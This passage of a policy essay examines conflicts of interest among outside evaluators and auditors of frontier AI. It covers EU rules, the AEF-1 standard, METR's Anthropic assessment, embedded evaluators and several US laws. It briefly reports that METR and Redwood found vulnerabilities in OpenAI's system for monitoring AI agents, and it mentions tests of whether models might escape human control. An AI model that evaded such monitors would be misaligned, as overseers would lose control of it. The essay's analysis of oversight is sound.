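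In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) compared a March draft with the rules of two other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish experts' declarations of interests. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also objected that the draft covered contracts but left out research funding, free computing and seats on advisory boards.

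Uuk proposed phasing in strict limits on experts' past ties to developers. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer, provided they had no current ties to any developer, so that the EU could attract people from industry. After that, a conflict with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. Uuk also wanted an immediate rule barring experts from working for a developer for 12 months after an evaluation, so that they would have less reason to please a future employer.

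The final regulation added the declarations and the power to end an appointment, both of which Uuk had requested, but it has no waiting period before an expert joins a developer. However, outside lawyers and specialists whom a developer hires to read the Commission's confidential files must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation. That rule protects confidential information, but a similar duty for evaluators would at least show how often they take jobs with the companies they have tested.

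The regulation is much stronger on access to models. The Commission can demand access to everything a developer's own employees can see, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also require the developer to switch off software that would record the tests. An expert who gets access by law has less reason to fear that a critical report will end it, though an evaluator that also does voluntary work with the same developer could still lose its voluntary access. Legal access also matters because voluntary access can be incomplete. Uuk points out that METR had limited access to information it considered important for interpreting the results when it tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025.

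The Commission can recruit experts through an open call or a tender, or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. The panel already has a chair and a vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The ties that the Commission must consider under the regulation do not include having helped write the Code of Practice. Someone who drafted its safety chapter could therefore later test whether a model's developer had followed it, and might be reluctant to report that the chapter was too weak. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking experts to declare any work on the code and pairing those who drafted it with someone who did not.

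## How strong are AI evaluators' own independence rules?

The EU can set conditions for the experts it appoints, but most outside testing of frontier models still depends on private agreements between developers and evaluators, so evaluators have written their own independence rules. One set, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that includes METR, Transluce, Guidelight and the Center for Democracy and Technology. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch in San Diego, Transluce described the network as "working in the public interest" and promised a new standard for independent evaluations.

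The Forum's members carry out evaluations themselves, so they report against a standard that evaluators wrote. METR, whose staff contributed to AEF-1, fills in the standard's checklist for its own reports. This is a mild version of Larkfield's position. Every member gains if its own funding, staff and friendships meet the standard, but all of them lose credibility if the standard is too easy to meet. No public body had written one.

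### What AEF-1 forbids and what it makes evaluators disclose

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 sets a pass-or-fail condition that the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under this wording, a fee is a problem only if it amounts to control. A developer that provides 5% of an evaluator's income hardly controls it, and one that provides 90% almost certainly does, but this is much less clear when the developer is one of six clients that pay equal amounts.

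Evaluators disagree about whether to accept payment from AI companies. METR refuses it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they would be in larger and older industries. Either policy could be combined with a rule against AI companies controlling evaluators.

Section 2.4 requires only that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", so an evaluator with a serious conflict can meet the condition by reporting it. More specific items cover stakes that a developer's competitors own in the evaluator, shares that an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependants hold directly, and staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

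Suppose an evaluator tests an OpenAI model while one of its testers also works part-time for OpenAI. Section 2.2 would not prevent this, because one part-time job would not give OpenAI control of the evaluator. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to report the job, but the evaluator could still call the evaluation independent if it met the standard's other conditions. An EU notified body could not do the same, because the tester would have to stay away from that client's products.

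### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticised the Forum in two blog posts. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), maps the ties between the Forum's members, AI companies and charities. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, Guidelight's chief executive once advised OpenAI on policy and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR.

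People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The second post, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), concluded that the standard was full of loopholes. The table compares the main criticisms with AEF-1's wording.

| Criticism | Relevant wording in AEF-1 | Does the criticism hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No look-back period | Staff who "simultaneously" work for a developer | Yes, for this question. The general duty to disclose may still cover past jobs |
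| No check on job offers | The same question | Yes, with the same qualification |
| Weak on family ties | Shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly | Largely. A sibling's shares or a spouse's job are not on this list |
| Weak on competitors | Bars control by the developer under test; competitors' stakes need disclosure | Partly. A rival's stake must be public, but a rival's control is not expressly barred |
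| Donors may hold shares in AI companies | No specific checklist question, according to Bak-Coleman | Yes, though the influence is indirect |
| Future access can be used as leverage | No specific checklist question, according to Bak-Coleman | Yes, though a disclosure rule could do little about it |

The general duty in section 2.4 partly covers most of these points, because a pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict. But it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. A specific question is harder to overlook, and it is easier to prove that someone answered it falsely.

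The missing look-back period is the easiest fault to fix. AEF-1 asks about current employment, while the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives two examples of past work that AEF-1's question misses. One researcher consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of OpenAI's models. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. Both researchers had described their work for OpenAI on their websites, and neither case is evidence of a biased finding.

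The shortage of experts is a reason to let such people take part, but it doesn't justify leaving their previous jobs off a disclosure form. A four-year look-back would only add to what evaluators disclose, so it would exclude nobody.

The gap on family ties could matter in a field this small. The item on spouses' shares would not cover a spouse's seat on a developer's board, such as Paul Christiano's seat on the board of OpenAI's foundation, although METR says Christiano joined only after the investigation that his spouse helped lead.

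Donors are a harder problem, because an evaluator could benefit from a developer's success through its funder without owning any shares. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, is funded by a $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's next wave of funding, which Stan puts at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings by AI companies.

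However, a donor's shares in an AI company create a much weaker conflict than a fee from that company would. A donor who pays for safety research presumably wants to learn of dangers, and one critical report may barely affect the company's share price. METR also has more than a dozen named supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, so it depends less on any one of them. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but its stated rule does not mention people who only own shares in those companies. Asking major donors to declare large holdings in AI companies would show whether the concern is serious.

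Bak-Coleman goes further and calls the evaluations "clearly captured". The ties do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because they do not show that developers' actions changed any finding. The criticisms are much stronger as an account of what the standard should require.

### METR's outsider test

METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is broader than AEF-1's specific questions. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person involved contributed to the assessment. They must then ask whether publishing those details would make "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" trust the assessment materially less.

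This test has no fixed list of ties, so it can cover a job offer, a close friendship or a sibling's shares. It resembles the accountants' test of how a reasonable and informed third party would see a relationship. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine an outsider's reaction, and they may overestimate how much a stranger would trust a colleague they know and like.

The wording Bak-Coleman quotes also covers conflicts "of staff working on the risk assessment". METR's need for access and its reliance on donors affect the whole organisation, so replacing one staff member would not remove either conflict. Bak-Coleman applies the test to the whole network of funders and evaluators, and suggests imagining that an oil company's safety evaluators had similar ties. Many outsiders would probably trust those evaluators less. METR could find out what outsiders think by showing them a few anonymised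 cases before deciding who may work on an assessment.

### Job talks during the Anthropic assessment

METR's policy faced a difficult case in 2026, when a small METR team investigated from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, the team put in the combined hours of two or three full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving around twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

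One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work, and METR disclosed all of this when it published the assessment. METR accurately answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment, because the person did not work for Anthropic.

Disclosure worked in that outsiders learned of the conflict from METR and could criticise how METR had handled it. Answering the specific question in AEF-1 would not have revealed the conflict. The person also turned the job down, so no evaluator left for the company they had just assessed.

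But METR's safeguard was weaker than the main alternative. The international ethics code for accountants requires firms to have their audit staff report job negotiations with a client. It suggests removing the person from the audit to eliminate the threat to independence, or reviewing the person's significant judgements to reduce it. METR chose a review. Removing one person from such a small team might have delayed the work or deprived it of scarce expertise, but each member of a small team also has more influence over the result.

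Readers also had little means of acting on the disclosure by checking the evidence themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

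Readers knew from the disclosure that one person's judgement might be biased, but they couldn't check that judgement because of the redactions. A second evaluator could have helped by reading the unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it agreed. Anthropic would have had to trust one more organisation with its secrets, which is a real drawback, but readers would no longer have depended on a single team.

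Experiments on whether disclosure changes the behaviour of advisers and their audiences bear on this case too, but they come from other fields.

### Who controls the published text

An evaluator that takes no money can still lose control of its report. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic had a narrower right under the terms for the November assessment and for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

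| METR's work | Anthropic's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions; small changes, but the same conclusions |
| Review of the section on automated research, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence; METR shared its highest-level conclusions freely |

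A developer's right to veto a review is worse than a right to redact it, even if the developer never uses the veto, because readers see only the reviews the developer allowed and cannot tell how representative they are. There is no evidence here that Anthropic has vetoed a METR review. Under the November terms, METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it, so that readers would not mistake a redacted report for a complete one.

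METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic could have left that out, so the finding counts in METR's favour. Still, nobody can know what a team with no interest in future access would have written.

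The company also kept control over some of the questions. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. METR disclosed the change but could not insist on finishing the check, and a developer that can end a check midway has less need to influence its result.

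### How access creates dependence without payment

METR has said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It needs that access much as an auditor needs fees. Free use of the companies' models is a smaller benefit. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used this mostly for data analysis.

Evaluators' dependence on developers for access can bias the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators work with developers, five of them strict and five lenient. After each round of reports, developers invite back 90% of the lenient evaluators but only 60% of the strict ones. After three rounds, between three and four lenient evaluators would remain on average, but only about one strict one. Published findings would have become more favourable, and no conflict-of-interest form would reveal this, because no evaluator had changed its findings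 to please a developer.

These numbers are invented, and developers also have reasons to keep a strict evaluator. Shutting one out after a critical report would look bad, especially for a company that has promised outside assessments. An evaluator that works with several developers depends less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies, and METR reported that the companies gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier external evaluations. If one had withdrawn, METR could have published findings on the other three.

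METR has also criticised OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors AI agents inside the company and reported finding vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

Access also depends on what a developer's employees feel free to say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press ("OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks", October 2026). The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote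 that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company may legitimately discipline staff who mishandle secrets, even when they share them with an evaluator. But employees who cannot tell which conversations are safe may tell evaluators less, whatever the company intended. This could seriously weaken an assessment that relies on interviews. Developers could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what employees may discuss, and telling employees before the work starts.

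### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

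In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict.

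The objection about authority is the most persuasive, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic was able to drop the check on its computing power. The objection about staff is also somewhat persuasive, given the size of METR's team that autumn. But Gyges's suggestion that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight seems too strong, because METR's access led to a published finding that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold.

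The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Its staff will assess the newest models' alignment, test their safeguards and attack the models to find weaknesses. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund the evaluation work directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

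Anthropic says that its evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it has built some of its own work around Anthropic's product, so a damaging report might embarrass it in front of clients. A firm that relies on a tool also has good reason to learn its faults, though it may prefer to do so privately. Anthropic concedes that money from a common pool or a government would be better, and says it is paying because neither source exists yet. Stanciuc adds that no standards yet determine what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

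Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which is developing biological tests for the EU's AI Office. SecureBio therefore works for both a developer and that developer's regulator. There is no sign that this has affected its work for either, but each client should know the terms of the other's contract.

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments in November 2026. One of the assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment for that reason alone. Goodfire would fail the control condition only if OpenAI controlled it. The public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

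Any bias from this tie would be towards harshness, since Anthropic might gain from bad news about OpenAI. A harsh assessor is less of a risk to the public than a lenient one. Confidentiality is a more serious concern, because embedded assessors can learn secrets a competitor would value. The investment was public long before the announcement, so OpenAI could have considered it and demanded protections.

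At two American heart associations, a guideline panel member with a tie to a company whose product competes with one in the guideline may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. Goodfire's researchers could similarly explain what they had found inside a model and let an assessor with no investment from the developer's competitors judge whether it is safe.

### Stricter proposals

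*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes limits on lead auditors' shareholdings and on the role of a developer's recent employees. These limits would prohibit some of what AEF-1 only requires evaluators to disclose. The METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI could still have contributed under them, but with a smaller role in judging OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to have outside accreditation, whereas evaluators complete the AEF-1 checklist themselves.

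Their paper also grades audits on four levels, from checks of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. These levels would help readers see how much an audit could have found. A short review based only on a developer's own report, like METR's October review of Anthropic, is much less likely to uncover a hidden problem than eleven weeks of work inside the company, even if the two are equally independent.

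Governments have so far worked together more on how to test models than on who should test them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, issued in July 2026, calls outside evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. But the document covers only automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests. It does not cover interviews or reviews of internal records, which were central to METR's work at Anthropic.

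Better methods would also make conflicts of interest less dangerous, because clear tests leave evaluators less discretion to misuse. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. For now, evaluators have to rely heavily on judgement, so the standard for their independence needs to be stricter than it would be if anyone could repeat their tests.

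## What do American laws and agreements require of AI auditors?

In 2026, California, Illinois and the White House each turned to outside auditors to check AI developers. Their rules differ on who writes the standards and what ties an auditor may have to the company it audits. The table compares these rules with those in a draft federal bill. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor that a government has approved to assess AI.

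| Instrument | Who writes the standard | Who may audit | Ties | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Each IVO proposes its own methods | IVOs that a state agency designates | IVOs must manage conflicts, and fees may not depend on results | The agency can suspend or end a designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors follow recognised industry standards where these exist | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Bans self-review, job talks during an audit and other ties likely to impair independence | The agency can remove auditors and refer cases to the attorney general |
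| Illinois SB 315 | The state sets duties, and developers write their own safety frameworks | An independent third party | The audit report must disclose staff conflicts | The attorney general |
| White House accord | The companies, together | An "independent" auditor or evaluator | No definition of independence | Nobody outside the companies |
| Draft Great American AI Act | A federal centre | IVOs that the centre licenses | The centre would write the rules | The centre and the attorney general |

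### Who writes the standards in California?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that he also called on the federal government to pass national rules.

California's legislators changed their minds about who should write the standards. The first bill summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a plan for the state's attorney general to designate private regulators. If one of them had certified a model that later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. That would have given a private certificate some of the legal force of an EU harmonised standard.

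By June 2026 the bill had lost this presumption and assigned the writing of standards to a new state commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), lists the commission's seven members: two from businesses that develop or use AI, an academic, representatives of civil society and of workers, the attorney general and the head of the state accountancy board. The commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced one for developers that wanted to show they did more. Outside experts could have submitted advanced standards, and the commission could have consulted auditors. Larkfield could therefore have proposed a clause, but the state commission would have had to adopt it.

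The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for every use of AI, from health care to finance. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and court review. TechNet, which represents technology companies, warned of conflicting state rules and pointed to separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut. The objection about expertise was serious, but the Chamber's preferred alternative was established standards bodies, which take years to reach consensus and draw many of their experts from industry.

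The final law does not create a commission. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an IVO. The agency must consider existing standards, including those published by AI auditors and developers, but it does not have to write a standard for AI models. Applicants must submit the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. In practice, each IVO will write or choose the standard it applies, and the agency will decide whether the IVO is competent to do so.

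The agency may still steer IVOs towards common standards. It must convene working groups to help identify them, and an IVO can lose its designation for failing to follow "appropriate standards". But the law doesn't require the agency to make all IVOs use the same test. In its application, Larkfield could propose that safeguards must block 90% of hacking requests, while a competitor proposed 99%. If the agency approved both, developers could choose the easier test, as bond issuers shopped for ratings.

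This arrangement does let an IVO replace an outdated test without waiting for a committee. Each IVO must also send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods and any funding changes that could affect its independence. Someone who compared the summaries might notice a lenient threshold, unless the IVO had redacted it as a trade secret.

SB 813's rules on conflicts of interest are fairly flexible. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts and is free of the developer's control. SB 813 does not expressly prohibit an IVO from advising the developers it assesses, though the agency could add such a ban to its criteria.

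SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer will still want a favourable report to show a jury, but the report will protect it much less than the original presumption would have.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the main outside group behind it. Other supporters included Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms and could gain customers from the law. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the June version because the commission would set standards and separate auditors would apply them. The final law largely dropped that separation. The Assembly committee's July list of supporters included neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, though both had publicly backed the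 Illinois bill.

### Which ties does AB 1405 forbid?

AB 1405 is much stricter about auditors' relationships with their clients. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law, such as those that SB 53 requires of large developers. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets four main limits:

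- **Self-review:** an auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any control or assessment that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- **Other relationships:** it may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie by itself.
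- **Job talks:** people working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they take part.
- **Former employees:** an auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

These rules forbid some of what AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, only requires them to disclose. A member of a covered audit team cannot legally negotiate a job with the developer during the audit, even if a colleague reviews that member's work. But the member can start negotiating the day after the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months.

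AB 1405 also requires the audit report to describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably fix each fault. If the developer follows this advice, the same auditor may be judging its own suggestion a year later. It is unclear whether a suggestion in a report would count as materially designing a control. The agency could settle the question by regulation before 2029.

The law counts licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow state accountancy law and the standards of their professional body, the AICPA. Those standards also require independence, but the AICPA, whose members sell the audits, writes many of the rules. Congress ended that arrangement for public companies' auditors in 2002. If the state agency later adopts stricter independence rules for AI auditors, the exemption for accountants appears to cover those too.

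Auditors must give the agency their qualifications, a description of their services and the standards they use, and the agency will publish this information. The agency does not have to test an auditor's competence before registering it, so registration is not accreditation. The agency's website must also state that registration is not an endorsement.

Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. It must pass cases against licensed accountants to the California Board of Accountancy. The law does not provide for routine inspections like those of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and it requires auditors to give their reports to the client, not to the public, so outsiders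 would rarely have enough evidence to report a lenient audit.

The audit firm's own staff will often be the only people who know about a violation. AB 1405 forbids firms from preventing employees from reporting violations or punishing those who do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, reports that a coalition of trade groups called similar protections unnecessary because existing laws already covered whistleblowers. The Business Software Alliance objected more broadly that AI auditing lacked settled standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. That description was fair, but it is also a reason to regulate auditors before more laws make audits compulsory.

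### Could Larkfield lawfully draft, advise and audit?

Larkfield could hold all three roles in California, as long as it did not audit its own work for a client. The table is based on the two laws as they will stand from 2029, and the fees come from the earlier example.

| What Larkfield wants to do | Is it lawful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help the state's working groups identify a standard, then audit against it | Yes | Neither law lists drafting as a conflict |
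| Use its own test as an IVO | Yes, if the agency designates it | SB 813 asks applicants to propose their methods |
| Advise one developer and audit another | Usually | The limits mainly concern ties to the company under audit |
| Design a developer's hacking test, then audit that test for legal compliance | No | AB 1405 bans self-review |
| Earn $5 million from advising a developer on other matters and $1 million from auditing it | Probably not | The advisory income would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
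| Design a developer's safeguards, then assess the model's general risks | Unclear | The assessment may not be a covered audit |

The last case could become an important loophole. An IVO may assess how dangerous a model is without checking whether its developer has complied with any law, and SB 813 does not require IVOs to audit compliance. AB 1405's ban on self-review applies only to covered audits, so these wider assessments may be exempt, even though they could matter more for safety. The agency could close the loophole by writing the same ban into its criteria for IVOs. Those criteria are due a year before the register, so IVOs could also be working before AB 1405's limits have any practical effect.

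Sitting on a working group could become more valuable to Larkfield. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. A private standard that became widely recognized could therefore bind auditors in California without any public body having voted on its wording. Larkfield's director could help write such a standard, which Larkfield's competitors would then have to follow.

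### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Starting on 1 January 2028, SB 315 will require yearly audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

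Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist for AI auditing. They check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework it wrote. An adviser who helped write that framework and later became the auditor would have a conflict of interest, because it would be reviewing its own work.

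The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose any conflicts they had and explain how the auditor manages conflicts. That list does not expressly include conflicts held by the firm itself, such as a large advisory contract. State officials can read the full report, but the developer has to publish only a high-level summary, so the public may never see the disclosures.

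### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it calls for:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
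3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. They will therefore write the standards, choose the auditors and decide what to do about the findings. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The board committee is the accord's closest equivalent to an enforcer, and its independence will depend on which directors each company appoints.

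The deadlines that the White House published on 3 December create a further difficulty, because companies must hire their auditors before they have to finish the standards the auditors are supposed to use. Stan reports that each company must hire its external auditor, form its internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The minimum internal standards for those controls are due on 31 January 2027, by which time the companies also aim to have held the first meeting of the board committee.

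A developer in a hurry might ask its new auditor to help write the standards. The accord does not forbid this, though the auditor would then be reviewing its own work. The developer could avoid the problem by letting the auditor comment only on whether a draft standard is clear enough to check, and having staff or a separate adviser decide its content.

People who sell audits have asked for tighter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to submit to independent quality reviews. Both have a commercial interest in rules that favour established firms, but without tighter rules a developer could hire the cheapest or friendliest auditor and still keep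 its promise.

### A federal framework the public cannot read

The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before their release, based on an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

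Some details can reasonably stay secret, since publishing a hacking test might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rules about who may test a model and which ties testers must declare. While the framework remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it contains such rules.

Government testers can also face pressure from within government. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House's influence over the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had raised concerns about the centre's independence. Officials at the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This is not evidence that anyone changed a test result. But an administration that has publicly praised its accord with six companies might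 not welcome bad results for their models, so public testers need protection from politicians as well as developers.

### What Congress and the developers have proposed

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) in June. It would let a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organisations (IVOs), write rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and suspend or revoke their licences. The centre would receive the audit results and could refer cases to the attorney general. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records.

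This is closer to the American system for financial auditors than anything in California's laws, because a public body would write the rules for auditors and discipline those who broke them. The draft also addresses weak standards by having an IVO assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, as well as whether the developer had followed it. An auditor who found a threshold too low could say so instead of passing every model that met it. However, the developer would still hire the IVO, which might hesitate to call its client's whole framework inadequate. The draft would also give IVOs a good deal of discretion, so its value would depend heavily on the centre's conflict-of-interest rules.

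OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's bill, which includes a duty to disclose auditors' conflicts. Anthropic went further in a legislative proposal it published in June. Under it, an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could not have major conflicts. The evaluator would publish its own view of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate, and could generally publish its concerns as long as it protected confidential information. That would give evaluators more freedom than METR had under the older agreement that let Anthropic veto a review.

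The proposal does not define a "major" conflict or specify whether an ordinary audit fee counts as a financial interest. It also calls for governments to fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, which Anthropic has said would be better than paying evaluators itself.

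## Does it help to change who chooses and pays the auditor?

American laws and agreements mostly let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. The strongest evidence on whether this matters comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

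### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to be audited every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports the readings to the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The scheme already had some safeguards. For example, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

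The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. From 2009, a random half of them had to use a new system with four parts:

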